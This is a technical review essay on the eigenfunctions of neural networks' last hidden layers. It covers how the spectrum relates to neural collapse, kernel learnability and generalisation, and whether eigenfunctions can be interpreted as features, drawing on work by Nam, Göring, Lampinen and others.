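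Abrahao then measured activations in the second-to-last layer of 14 pretrained language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, grouped the tokens into ten categories, and split the variance into three parts. In 13 of the models, 79–91% of the variance was between contexts that preceded the same token, 4–13% was between tokens of the same category, and 4–12% was between categories. In GPT-2 XL, whose category means lay nearly along one line, variation between contexts that preceded the same token still accounted for 69%. Larger models did not consistently have less of this variation, so it probably did not arise because the models were too small or their training stopped too early.

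Some of this variation is unavoidable. Suppose a model has to choose between two tokens, and let q(x) be its probability for the first one, given that the next token is one of the two. With the usual softmax, q(x) depends on u·Φ(x), where u is the difference between the two tokens' last-layer weights. Let I be the mutual information between the choice and the context, in nats, q̄ the average of q(x), and R the length of u. Abrahao proves that

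E|Φ(x) − E[Φ(x)]|² ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²,

where the averages run over contexts in which one of the two tokens follows. The proof has three steps. The information I is at most Var(q)/(q̄(1 − q̄)). The variance of q is at most 1/16 of the variance of u·Φ(x), because the logistic function that turns u·Φ(x) into a probability never has a slope above ¼. Finally, the variance of u·Φ(x) is at most R² times the left-hand side.

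If both tokens are equally common and the context always determines which one occurs, I is ln 2 and the lower bound is about 2.8/R². In 286 pairs of tokens from four models, the variance of u·Φ(x) always exceeded the lower bound for that pair, by a median factor of 21. The theorem proves that a language model cannot give all contexts for such a pair the same activations, but it explains only a small part of the variation that Abrahao measured.

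The Pythia models also developed differently during training from ResNet18, whose leading eigenfunctions dominated early and stayed dominant. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories rose abruptly after 32 to 64 steps and peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps. It fell to 5–7% by the middle of training, then grew again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. In contrast, *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) found that variation within classes decreased over training in small transformers on synthetic next-token tasks. The class means also tended to approach the geometry that the labels determine, which was SELI where the labels were imbalanced. Transformers can therefore collapse on next-token prediction in principle, and the obstacle in language models is more likely to be the text they learn from.

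## Does the spectrum predict how well a network generalises?

A network can use the minimum number of eigenfunctions and still make wrong predictions on new inputs. A linear model on fixed features is the easiest case for judging whether the spectrum is related to test error, because the theory there is nearly complete.

### Kernel regression with fixed features

Suppose that Φ stays fixed, that the labels contain no noise, and that there are fewer training examples n than activations p. Many weight vectors then fit the examples exactly. We take the shortest one, which gradient descent from zero also finds, and call the resulting function f̂. The learnability L_k is the average of ⟨f̂, e_k⟩/⟨f*, e_k⟩ over random training sets, or the fraction of the target's coefficient along e_k that the model recovers. Nam and colleagues take the term from a 2023 paper by James Simon and co-authors and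 give the formula

L_k = ρ_k/(ρ_k + κ),

where κ is the number that makes all the learnabilities add up to n. An eigenfunction with eigenvalue κ has a learnability of one half. More examples lower κ, so weaker eigenfunctions become learnable.

The sum comes from the geometry of the weights. If the weights w* produce the target, the shortest weights that fit the examples are Sw*, where S is the projection onto the span of the n training activation vectors. For the target e_k, the model recovers the fraction u_k·S u_k. The eigenvectors u_k form an orthonormal basis, so these fractions add up to the trace of S, which is n if the training activation vectors are linearly independent. Each example therefore adds one unit of learnability, which is divided among the eigenfunctions. The sum is exact for any n, but the formula for the individual L_k is an approximation for large n.

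The expected test error is approximately

Σ_k (1 − L_k)² ⟨e_k, f*⟩² / (1 − (1/n) Σ_j L_j²).

The numerator is what the model misses on average. The denominator is less than one, so dividing by it increases the error, which accounts for how the fit varies from one training set to the next. Any part of the target outside the span of the activations has zero learnability and counts in full in the numerator.

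In the polynomial example with x from −1 to 1, the eigenvalues are 1.121, 0.333 and 0.079. For two training examples, κ is about 0.129 and the learnabilities are about 0.90, 0.72 and 0.38. The predicted test error for the target x² is 0.107, compared with 0.2 for a model that always outputs zero. For other targets with the same mean square of 0.2, the predicted error is 0.008 along e_1, 0.059 along e_2 and 0.289 along e_3, which is worse than always outputting zero.

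Two examples are far too few for a large-n formula, but in this case we can calculate the exact answer. If the training inputs are a and b, the difference between x² and the fitted function is

(x − a)(x − b)/(1 + (a + b)² + a²b²).

Averaging the square of this over x, a and b gives a test error of about 0.14 instead of 0.107. But the exact learnabilities agree with the formula to within 0.01.

The spectrum and n fix all the learnabilities, but how much each one affects the error depends on the target. With the same spectrum and the same two examples, the predicted error ranges from 0.008 to 0.289 depending on the target. A model generalises well from few examples if most of the target lies along its strong eigenfunctions, a property that Canatar and colleagues call task-model alignment. This also explains why one of their two pairs of digits was easier to tell apart than the other, even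 though the spectra were nearly the same.

### What the decay rate leaves out

A simple summary of the spectrum, such as how fast the eigenvalues decay, may not be enough to predict how well a network generalises. Suppose there are infinitely many eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues ρ_k = k^(−a). For a = 2, the learnability falls to one half at about the 64th eigenfunction with 100 examples, and at about the 637th with 1,000.

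How much the extra examples help depends on the target. If its squared coefficients fall like k^(−b), the test error falls like n^(−β), where β is the smaller of b − 1 and 2a. For b = 2, doubling the eigenvalue decay rate a from 2 to 4 leaves β at 1. For b = 6, raising a from 1.5 to 3 increases β from 3 to 5. If the target's largest coefficients belong to weak eigenfunctions, faster eigenvalue decay increases the test error.

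An equivalent formula appears in Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*. For inputs with d dimensions,

β = min(α_T − d, 2α_S)/d,

where α_S is the decay rate of the model's kernel in Fourier space and α_T describes the smoothness of the target in the same way. Suppose α_T − d is 2 and the kernel is not the limiting factor. The exponent is then 1 in two dimensions but 0.02 in a hundred, where halving the error takes 2⁵⁰ times as many examples. To avoid this, the target has to become smoother as the dimension grows.

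### Why the formula fails for an ordinary last layer

Most image classifiers have more training examples than activations. ResNet18 has 512 activations and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Each learnability is at most 1, so 512 of them cannot add up to 50,000, and no positive κ satisfies the condition. Without a penalty on the weights, the examples determine the best weights uniquely, so every eigenfunction with a positive eigenvalue has learnability 1, however small the eigenvalue.

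If a part of the target with mean square σ² lies outside the span of the activations, the test-error formula becomes

σ² n/(n − p).

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the factor n/(n − p) is 1.01. The eigenvalues have dropped out of the formula, leaving the share of the target that the eigenfunctions don't cover, which is one minus the total cumulative quality. Weight decay brings the eigenvalues back because its shrinkage factor, ρ_k/(ρ_k + λ), has the same form as the learnability. But the researcher chooses λ, while κ follows from the number of examples.

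A more serious problem is that the theory assumes the feature map does not depend on the training labels. In an ordinary network, the hidden layers are trained on the same labels as the last layer. The last layer can then fit 10,000 shuffled labels perfectly from 512 activations, which would be practically impossible with features chosen without seeing the labels. A good fit on the training set is therefore no evidence that the features are good.

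The assumption does hold for transfer learning if one freezes the hidden layers of a network trained on another dataset and trains a new last layer. The new task's labels have not influenced the feature map, so the total cumulative quality should predict the new test error well. Nam and colleagues also connect total quality to performance after fine-tuning. In their CIFAR-10 experiment with pretrained and random weights, initial quality was a useful guide to final quality even though the features changed during training, but they tested only three starting points.

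### Few eigenfunctions, wrong answers

For networks that learn their own features, we have to rely on experiments. Nam and colleagues designed one to separate low rank from good performance. They wrote the correct label into the first ten pixels of every MNIST training image, one pixel per class. In the test images, they wrote a random label into the same pixels.

When all the layers were trained, the network learned to use the ten pixels and ignored the handwritten digit. Its test accuracy was 10.0%, as expected, since a random label is correct one time in ten. With frozen hidden layers, test accuracy was 74.4%. Random features mix the ten pixels with the other 774, so the last layer probably could not easily isolate them and had to use the digit as well.

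The table compares this experiment with four others. D_LR, the low-rank measure, is close to zero if the network uses only as many eigenfunctions as it has outputs.

| network and data | condition | D_LR | test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST with labels in pixels | all layers trained | 0.0087 | 10.0% |
| | last layer only | 0.63 | 74.4% |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | correct labels | 0.031 | 95.0% |
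| | 10% of labels shuffled | 0.042 | 66.1% |
| | all labels shuffled | 0.034 | 9.5% |
| convolutional network on MNIST | all layers trained | 0.043 | 99.1% |
| | last layer only | 0.51 | 96.8% |
| MNIST with targets divided by α | α = 0.2 | 0.049 | 92.7% |
| | α = 2 | 0.11 | 92.4% |
| | α = 20 | 0.56 | 88.3% |
| VGG16 on CIFAR-100 | with batch normalisation | 0.073 | 72.0% |
| | without batch normalisation | 0.66 | 21.7% |

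In the first experiment, the network that used the labels in its training images did not overfit in the usual sense. It would presumably have scored close to 100% if the test images had also contained the correct labels. Its eigenfunctions had high quality under the training distribution but low quality under the test distribution, and no measurement on the training distribution alone could have revealed the difference.

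The shuffled labels avoid this problem, because the training and test images come from the same distribution. D_LR hardly changed as test accuracy fell to chance. (The 95.0% for correct labels looks too high for 10,000 training images. ResNet18 scored 94.8% elsewhere in the paper with all 50,000, so the number may come from a run on the full dataset.) A low D_LR therefore does not show that a network has learned anything true about the data. A network with a high D_LR can also generalise, since the convolutional network with frozen features classified 96.8% of the MNIST test images correctly.

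### Comparisons on the same task

The evidence is more favourable on whether D_LR can identify the better of two networks trained on the same correctly labelled data. This question is also more useful, because in practice one rarely has to choose between a network trained on correct labels and one trained on random labels.

Nam and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with learning rates of 0.005, 0.05 and 0.2. D_LR was 0.053, 0.025 and 0.039 respectively, so the middle learning rate gave the lowest D_LR, and it also gave the best test accuracy. The network trained with the smallest learning rate used more than 100 eigenfunctions, while the other two networks used the minimum of 100. In further comparisons of learning rates in the 2024 paper, the better networks also had second to C-th eigenvalues that were closer to equal, where C is the number of classes, and a larger drop after the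 C-th.

However, these differences are small. All three values are below 0.1, the cutoff for the minimal regime, so checking only whether a network is in that regime would not have separated them. The standard deviations between runs were 0.004 to 0.010, so the gap between the values at the two larger learning rates is less than twice its uncertainty.

For weight decay, the strongest of the three settings had both the lowest D_LR and the best accuracy. Comparisons between architectures are less consistent. ResNet18 had a lower D_LR and a higher accuracy than VGG16 on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 VGG16 had the lower D_LR and the lower accuracy. Even where a lower D_LR does go with higher accuracy, a large difference in D_LR can correspond to a small difference in accuracy. When the targets were divided by α, raising α from 0.2 to 2 more than doubled D_LR but lowered accuracy by only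 0.3 percentage points.

In his thesis, Nam describes the correlation between performance and closeness to the minimal regime as strong, and leaves the mechanism to future work.

Batch normalisation had by far the largest effect, raising the accuracy of VGG16 by 50 percentage points. The 2024 paper also reports an increase from 47% to 78% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. In those earlier experiments, the networks without batch normalisation had not fully fitted their training sets when Nam and colleagues stopped after 1,200 epochs, at 94% training accuracy. In the later version, VGG16 without batch normalisation reached 99.5% training accuracy and still classified new images poorly, so incomplete training does not explain its result.

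VGG16's high D_LR and low accuracy may have a common cause in its earlier layers, so we can't conclude that it failed because its last hidden layer had too many strong eigenfunctions. Batch normalisation changes the training of every layer. Without it, the third to sixth stages of VGG16 differed little from each other in quality and spectrum, so Nam and colleagues suspect that training mainly changed the fully connected layers at the end. If the earlier layers extract little useful information, the last hidden layer has to combine many weak functions to fit the training set, which would explain both the high D_LR and the low accuracy.

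The reverse can also happen, when an early layer discards information but the last layer still has few eigenfunctions. The stride of a convolution is the number of pixels its filter moves at each step. In one variant of ResNet18, reducing the first stride to 1 increases the number of activations in the first stage from 4,096 to about 16,000, while the last hidden layer has 512 in both cases. A larger stride can lose details that distinguish similar classes, and later layers can't restore them. But the last layer can still represent the remaining distinctions, right or wrong, with one eigenfunction per output.

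### A steeper learning curve

The amount of data affects both D_LR and test error. Nam and colleagues trained ResNet18 on increasingly large parts of CIFAR-10. Its test error and loss fell roughly as a power law in the number of images, and the power law became steeper near 1,000 images. D_LR also began to fall faster at about that point. For comparison, they plotted results for a Gaussian process, a linear model with a fixed kernel.

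They relate the change to a theory by Noa Rubin and colleagues, which predicts that feature learning begins abruptly once there are enough examples. On this reading, the network behaves much like a kernel method at first, then learns features that let it improve more with each further example. The timing fits, but it does not show that the drop in D_LR caused the faster improvement. More images could have improved the early layers, which would lower both D_LR and the error.

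Göring and colleagues compared a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with kernel regression that used the network's own neural tangent kernel. The two learning curves were similar up to about 10,000 images, ten times the number at which ResNet18's learning curve bent. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a bend in a network's learning curve is different from its advantage over a kernel, and the networks and training procedures also differed. But together they make it unwise to treat 1,000 images as a general threshold.

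### The strength and the quality of feature learning

Göring and colleagues argue that most measures of feature learning capture how much a network's representation changes, which is a poor guide to whether the change is useful. They measure usefulness by taking the test error of kernel regression with the network's neural tangent kernel and subtracting the network's own test error. A large difference means the network has learned something its linearised version couldn't use.

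One of their tasks shows how large the difference can be. The input consists of 30 numbers, z_0 to z_29, each +1 or −1. The target is a sum of eight terms: z_1, z_7, z_0z_4, z_2z_7, z_3z_7, z_0z_2z_7, z_4z_5z_7 and z_0z_1z_2z_3z_4z_6z_7.

This is a staircase function, meaning its terms can be ordered so that each introduces exactly one new variable. A network can build on the shorter terms to learn the longer ones. With more than about 1,000 examples, the networks outperformed their kernels by orders of magnitude. The result was similar for a polynomial that depends on only three hidden directions of a 20-dimensional input.

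The kernel fails on the staircase because its learnabilities can add up to at most the number of training examples. For a fully connected network of infinite width, the initial neural tangent kernel treats all 30 variables alike, so every product of seven variables has the same eigenvalue and the same learnability. There are 2,035,800 such products, so with 20,000 examples each has a learnability below 1%. The longest term in the target is one of these products, and the kernel recovers almost nothing of it. Its mean squared error is therefore at least 0.98, out of a total mean square of 8. One of Göring and colleagues' networks reached a test loss of 0.0000002 with the same number of examples.

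CIFAR-10 suits kernels much better. The strong eigenfunctions of a convolutional network's neural tangent kernel vary slowly and depend mainly on pixels that are close together, as do many useful properties of photographs. Göring and colleagues found that the cumulative power of the target in these eigenfunctions correctly predicted which tasks the kernels would do well on.

They then tested three kinds of strength measure by training the same networks on correct and on shuffled labels. They argue that if a measure of strength also indicated quality, its values would have to differ between the two cases.

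The first measure was the change in the neural tangent kernel during training. On CIFAR-10, it was about the same for both kinds of labels. On the staircase function, the kernel changed more with correct labels once there were about 3,000 examples. But multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and barely changed the test error.

The second measure used by Göring and colleagues, and the one most relevant to the eigenfunctions of T, is the number of eigenfunctions needed for the cumulative utilisation to exceed 95%. This number did not distinguish correct from shuffled labels on either task. Nor did the spectra, which were qualitatively similar at widths of 400 and 1,000 and with two ways of scaling the weights. This similarity also counts against other predictors that use only the eigenvalues, such as the decay rate and the effective dimension, because similar spectra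 give similar values for both.

The third measure comes from work on superposition, the idea that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons. It estimates how much of a dimension each feature takes up in the layer. With correct labels and enough data, the first layer showed a distinctive pattern in which most values were near zero and a few were larger. The pattern faded in deeper layers, and the values depended heavily on the scale of the output.

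When Göring and colleagues compared the eigenfunctions with the target instead of the learned function, the count did follow the test error of the staircase networks closely. In other words, quality predicted generalisation and utilisation did not. (The caption of one of their figures says that cumulative quality is decoupled from generalisation, but the definition in the text uses the learned function, so the measure is utilisation.)

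The test with shuffled labels is strong evidence that low rank does not guarantee good generalisation. It is weaker evidence against the claim that, among networks trained on the same correct labels, those with lower rank tend to generalise better, because a measure that does not distinguish random labels from correct ones can still help to choose a learning rate.

Measuring quality as an advantage over a kernel can also give a higher score to less adequate features. Suppose that on one task the kernel's error is 50% and the network's is 40%, while on another they are 6% and 5%. The difference is ten times as large on the first task, though the network's features are clearly more adequate for the second. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that a network can generalise well with little change to its representation if the initial kernel already suits the task.

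### Why quality predicts so well

Quality's success as a predictor is less impressive than it seems, because at the minimum a network's leading eigenfunctions span the same space as its outputs. The eigenfunctions' cumulative quality is then just the overlap between the outputs and the correct answers.

For example, suppose a network has a single output that is always +1 or −1, and the inputs come from two equally common classes labelled +1 and −1. If the network classifies a fraction a of the inputs correctly, the inner product of its output with the target is a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1. If its only strong eigenfunction is the output itself, the quality of that eigenfunction is (2a − 1)², which is 0.81 at 95% accuracy and zero at 50%. Quality on the test set is thus another way of expressing test accuracy, and computing it requires the test labels.

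Quality is more useful for diagnosing why a network fails. If the total quality over all eigenfunctions is low, the feature map is missing something that no choice of last-layer weights can supply. If the total is high but the leading eigenfunctions contribute little, the information is present but weak, so the last layer needs large weights and many training steps to use it. ResNet18 failed in the first way when trained greedily, layer by layer, even though it came about as close to the minimal regime as it did with ordinary training.

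Testing whether low rank itself improves generalisation would require changing the rank while keeping as much else as possible the same, for instance by adding a penalty on D_LR to the training loss. Varying the learning rate, batch normalisation or the architecture wouldn't be a clean test, because each also changes what the earlier layers learn. In their later paper, Nam and colleagues suggest that neural collapse may indicate rich training rather than good generalisation.

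Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, consider the distinction between lazy and rich training too coarse. They study the shape of task-relevant manifolds, which are the sets of activations produced by inputs of the same category. These manifolds untangle as a network learns features, and changes in their geometry reveal different stages and strategies of learning. Because this analysis uses the categories, it can detect differences between tasks that the eigenvalues miss. The choice of inputs would still matter, because a network that has fitted shuffled labels separates its training images perfectly by their assigned categories, and only new images can show that this separation does not generalise.

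## Can an eigenfunction be read as a feature?

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines a feature as a task-relevant property of an input, such as whether a sentence contains the word "cake". Such a property is a function of the input. An eigenfunction of T is too, so it is at least the right kind of object. But the last layer can form infinitely many functions, and defining features as eigenfunctions includes only at most p of them.

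### The case for the definition

Once we choose Φ and q, there are no settings to tune and no random seed, and the eigenvalues order the functions. The calculation takes minutes for a typical last layer.

Rotating the activations doesn't change the eigenfunctions or how the last layer learns, but it would completely change a description of the network in terms of single neurons.

The best argument for reading an eigenfunction as a feature is that, with frozen features and squared error, the last layer learns each eigenfunction's coefficient independently of the others. Only a basis of eigenfunctions has this property for every target, because the property requires T to map each basis function to a multiple of itself, which is the definition of an eigenfunction.

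The last two arguments assume gradient descent, with or without momentum. Nam and colleagues used gradient descent with momentum for their CIFAR experiments. For modular division and the digits with labels in their pixels, they used Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. Adam therefore treats the neurons individually, so rotating the activations changes the course of training.

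### Equal eigenvalues

For example, let x be uniform on [−1, 1], and let the two activations be relu(x) and relu(−x). At most one is active at a time, so their average product is zero. Each has mean square 1/6. The matrix M is therefore 1/6 times the identity, and every direction is an eigenvector.

The two activations, each multiplied by √6, are a pair of eigenfunctions. So are √3|x| and √3·x, which are their normalised sum and difference. The first pair suggests that the network detects positive and negative numbers separately, and the second suggests that it detects size and sign. T can't be used to decide which description is right.

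Exact ties are rare in practice, but when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, small changes to the inputs or neurons determine the eigenfunctions. If 51% of the inputs are positive, the eigenvalues become 0.170 and 0.163, and the eigenfunctions are the two rectified halves. If we instead keep the inputs balanced and shift the neurons to relu(x + 0.1) and relu(0.1 − x), the neurons overlap slightly around zero. The eigenvalues are then 0.2225 and 0.2212, and the eigenfunctions are an even function shaped much like |x| and an odd function close to a straight line.

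A classifier after neural collapse has the same problem on a larger scale, since C − 1 of its eigenvalues are equal. On CIFAR-10, which has six classes of animals and four of vehicles, one eigenfunction could be 0.82 on every animal and −1.22 on every vehicle. Another could be 2.24 on cats, −2.24 on dogs and zero elsewhere. But a function that separates cats, frogs and ships from the other seven classes has the same eigenvalue, as does one for any other split of the classes. Finding the eigenfunction that separates animals from vehicles in a trained network therefore would not show that the network had learned the concept of an animal.

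The usual reply is to interpret subspaces instead of individual functions. The eigenspace of a repeated eigenvalue is unique, and if that eigenvalue is well separated from the others, the eigenspace is much less sensitive to sampling error than the individual eigenfunctions are. In the rectifier example, this space contains all functions that are zero at x = 0 and linear on each side, which describes well what the two neurons can do.

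This reply works, but it makes the definition less informative. For the collapsed classifier, the subspace contains all combinations of the class labels that average to zero, and we could have found this subspace from the network's outputs without eigenfunctions. As a classifier gets closer to the minimal regime, we can distinguish fewer features using the definition.

Some of the summary measures also depend on which eigenfunctions are chosen within a subspace. If the network's only output is relu(x), the utilisations are 1 and 0 for the rectified halves but ½ and ½ for √3|x| and √3·x. The effective dimension of the utilisations is therefore either 1 or 2 for the same network. This does not affect collapsed classifiers, because their outputs fill the whole subspace and every eigenfunction in it has the same utilisation.

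### The scale of the activations

Rescaling one activation changes the eigenfunctions, although rotating the activations does not. In the polynomial example Φ = (1, x, x²), with x uniform from −1 to 1, the eigenvalues are 1.121, 0.333 and 0.079, and the straight line √3·x comes second. If we replace x² with 10x², the eigenvalues become 20.57, 0.432 and 0.333, and √3·x drops to third. The leading eigenfunction changes from 0.888 + 0.322x², which is nearly constant, to 0.037 + 2.174x², which is almost a pure parabola.

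The last layer can undo this change by dividing one weight by ten. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten also multiplies its activation by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten restores the original function. Two networks that agree on every input can therefore have different eigenfunctions, so the eigenfunctions depend on more than the function the network computes.

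The definition can be defended on the grounds that scale matters once the last layer has to learn something. With the larger activation, the squared weight needed for x² falls from 1 to 0.01, so weight decay hardly suppresses x². The straight line becomes harder to learn by comparison. Its eigenvalue is unchanged, but the largest eigenvalue, which limits the learning rate, is now 62 times as large as the straight line's instead of 3.4 times. If "feature" means something that is easy for the last layer to use, the order of the eigenfunctions should change with the scale.

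A definition that ignores both rotations and rescaling can depend only on the span of the activations. Every invertible matrix is a rotation followed by a rescaling of the axes and another rotation (counting reflections as rotations), so the definition must give the same answer for any two sets of activations that span the same functions. It could describe what the last layer can express, but it couldn't rank anything without other information, such as the target. Scaling each activation to mean square one removes the effect of neuron scale, but then rotations change the result.

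There is evidence that scale affects what whole networks learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built datasets with two hidden variables that both predicted the class. The "core" variable had the correct sign for 90% of examples, and the "shortcut" variable was no more reliable. They embedded each variable along a random direction in a 100-dimensional input and multiplied the shortcut by a larger factor than the core variable. With enough amplification, networks relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would, even when it was less reliable than the core variable.

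They found a similar effect in ResNet18 when the variables determined the colours of a circle and a square in an image. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable clue.

However, Hermann and colleagues changed the scale of the input, not of the last hidden layer. In their experiments, linear models showed little of this bias, while deeper nonlinear networks showed more. They also showed theoretically that, under several approximations, wide two-layer networks have the bias with ReLUs but not with linear neurons. This fits the theory of the last layer, where scale affects how fast a function is learned but, with enough data and time, not which function is learned. The experiments suggest that scale matters in general, but they don't show that the scale of the final activations is the right measure of a feature's importance.

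### More features than dimensions

Eigenfunctions are always orthogonal, but the properties people have names for usually aren't. Suppose a network has just two activations, one for "has fur" and one for "has four legs", each with mean zero and variance one. If their correlation is 0.1, the eigenfunctions are proportional to their sum and their difference, with eigenvalues 1.1 and 0.9. Even with a correlation this weak, each eigenfunction is a mixture of the two recognisable features.

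There are also at most p eigenfunctions with positive eigenvalues. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent many more than p features by giving each its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works if only a few features are active at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small ReLU networks learn such arrangements when they have to compress inputs with many rarely active features.

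Suppose, for example, that 1,000 features share 100 neurons. Each feature's direction is a random unit vector, and the feature's value is 0 on 99% of inputs and +1 or −1, with equal probability, on the rest. On average, ten features are active at once. The dot product of the activations with a feature's direction is the feature's value plus interference from the other features. This interference has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so we can usually tell whether the feature is active.

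The eigenfunctions reveal none of these features. Random-matrix theory predicts that the 100 eigenvalues lie between about 0.05 and 0.17, with no clear gaps. Each eigenfunction is a weighted sum of all 1,000 features, and the largest single contribution is typically only about 1% of the eigenfunction's mean square. Grouping the eigenfunctions into subspaces doesn't help either, because without gaps between eigenvalues the only natural subspace is the whole space.

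Researchers therefore often use a sparse dictionary instead. It approximates the activations as

Φ(x) ≈ c_1(x) d_1 + … + c_N(x) d_N,

where the number N of fixed vectors d_i can be much larger than p. The coefficients c_i(x) are usually non-negative, and training pushes most of them to zero for any given input. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns the vectors together with a rule for computing the coefficients.

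Sparsity can also favor one basis among several that T does not distinguish. In the rectifier example, describing an input with relu(x) and relu(−x) takes one non-zero coefficient, while describing it with √3|x| and √3·x takes two. A sparse dictionary would therefore use the first pair. Similarly, it could describe a collapsed classifier with one vector per class.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. Many of them were easy to interpret, including one for DNA sequences and one for legal language. An orthogonal decomposition of the same layer could have had at most 512 features.

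However, dictionaries lack the uniqueness that makes eigenfunctions attractive. A dictionary depends on the choice of N and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and can also depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries with about 131,000 vectors on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between different seeds. They concluded that a dictionary usefully decomposes the activations but is not a complete list of the features a model really uses.

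The best argument for eigenfunctions here is that the last layer is linear. In the example with 1,000 features, it has only 100 weights per output, so it can't weight each feature independently. Recovering a feature without interference requires a threshold, and the result is then no longer a linear function of the activations. In a network trained with squared error, the last layer can combine only p independent functions.

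This defence is weaker for language models, because a nonlinear softmax follows their last layer. Each token has its own direction, and the softmax can suppress small amounts of interference between tokens. The defence fails completely in earlier layers, where the next layer's neurons can apply thresholds. Reading eigenfunctions as features is therefore most defensible for the last hidden layer of a network with few outputs, the case that Nam and colleagues mainly studied.

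### Variance and use

Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the activations vary in one direction. Lampinen and colleagues tested how well this variation reflects what a network uses. They trained a four-layer fully connected network to compute two independent features from 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network had a separate output for each feature and learned to compute both perfectly, including on new inputs.

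In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer a linear regression could explain from each feature's value. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one only around 5%. In a plot of the first two principal components, the inputs formed two clusters according to the easy feature, and the hard feature was practically invisible.

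If a feature g has mean zero and mean square one, a regression on g explains ⟨g, T[g]⟩ of the activations' variance, which equals the eigenvalue when g is an eigenfunction. If both features were eigenfunctions, their eigenvalues would differ by a factor of at least ten, although the network computes them equally well.

The low-rank measure D_LR would also be misleading here. If the two outputs equaled the two features exactly, the difference in strength alone would put D_LR at about 0.23 or higher, even if the activations varied in no other direction. This is well above the cutoff of 0.1 for the minimal regime.

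The network still uses the hard feature, even though it is weak. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction associated with each feature. They could flip the network's answer about either feature without changing its answer about the other, except with extremely large shifts. The hard feature needed smaller shifts, as we would expect, because a direction with a tenth of the variance needs weights about 3.2 times as large to produce an output of the same size, so a shift along it has a correspondingly larger effect.

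Part of the difference in variance comes from the order of learning, since the gap narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first. Another part arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For instance, it can compute "exactly one of A and B" as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These methods produce different intermediate results, and the activations may vary with those as well as with the final value. Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with a separate indicator for each possible pattern of the four relevant inputs. The gap disappeared when they did this and the network learned the hard feature first.

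Rare features also explained less variance, with a feature present in 10% of the inputs accounting for less than an equally difficult one present in half of them. Some of this difference is arithmetic. If both features shift the activations by the same amount, the rare one contributes only 36% as much variance, because 0.1 × 0.9 is 36% of 0.5 × 0.5.

We can't correct for these effects with a fixed rule, because they vary with the network and the task. On images of objects with different colours, textures and shapes, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour, the easiest feature to learn, most strongly. Residual networks represented shape most strongly, although it was the hardest to learn. Fully connected networks trained with Adam and a moderate rate of dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one once training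 had converged.

Utilisation was designed to separate use from strength, and at the last layer it does this well. Count the bias as one of the activations, as before, and remove the component along the eigenvector u_k from the activation vector. An output f then becomes

f − ⟨e_k, f⟩ e_k.

For a single output, the utilisation of e_k is therefore the share of the output's mean square that disappears when we remove e_k. This is a causal statement that holds however small the eigenvalue is. In the experiment with two features, the cumulative utilisation would reach only about one half after the easy feature, which would show that the network also relies on something weaker.

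It would not show what that something is. The hard feature might lie along a single eigenfunction or be spread over twenty of them with small utilisations. Utilisation also measures only how the last layer uses the activations. An eigenfunction of an earlier layer can have zero utilisation and still be essential, for example when a later layer multiplies two inputs together.

Lampinen and colleagues consider two other remedies and find neither sufficient. The first is to ignore variance and give every dimension equal weight. This would mostly amplify noise, because the network has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer are irrelevant to its behaviour. The second is to intervene on the network. Researchers usually choose what to intervene on with methods such as principal component analysis, so they may never test a weak feature. A strong intervention on one feature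 can also overwhelm another's contribution, so that there appears to be only one mechanism.

Utilisation avoids the problem of choosing targets, at least in the last layer, because it takes little enough computation to calculate for every eigenfunction. It should therefore accompany any list of leading eigenfunctions. In ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, strong eigenfunctions tended to have high utilisation, but that task has a hundred equally common classes of broadly the same kind. Lampinen and colleagues deliberately chose features of very different difficulty, and many practical tasks probably fall between these two cases.

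### Can people interpret them?

A function can be important to the last layer without being meaningful to a person. Eigenfunctions are also difficult to visualise when the input has many dimensions, as Nam and colleagues acknowledge. Utilisation and quality measure how many eigenfunctions a network uses and how well they fit the target, but not what any particular eigenfunction responds to.

The clearest exceptions come from tasks with a single output. One eigenfunction of the small single-input network came to match the step function, and one eigenfunction of ResNet18 encoded the digit when the network learned MNIST as a regression problem. Both eigenfunctions were easy to interpret because they were nearly the same as the network's output, but they did little to explain how the network arrived at that output.

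To interpret an unfamiliar eigenfunction, one could sort test images by the value of e_k(x) and look for what the images at each end have in common. The eigenvalue should be well separated from its neighbours, because otherwise any pattern may depend on an arbitrary choice of basis within a subspace. One should also check whether the pattern appears again in a second training run. Even a clear pattern can cover only a small part of the task. In the experiment with the easy and the hard feature, the leading component was perfectly interpretable but contained no sign of the other half of the task.

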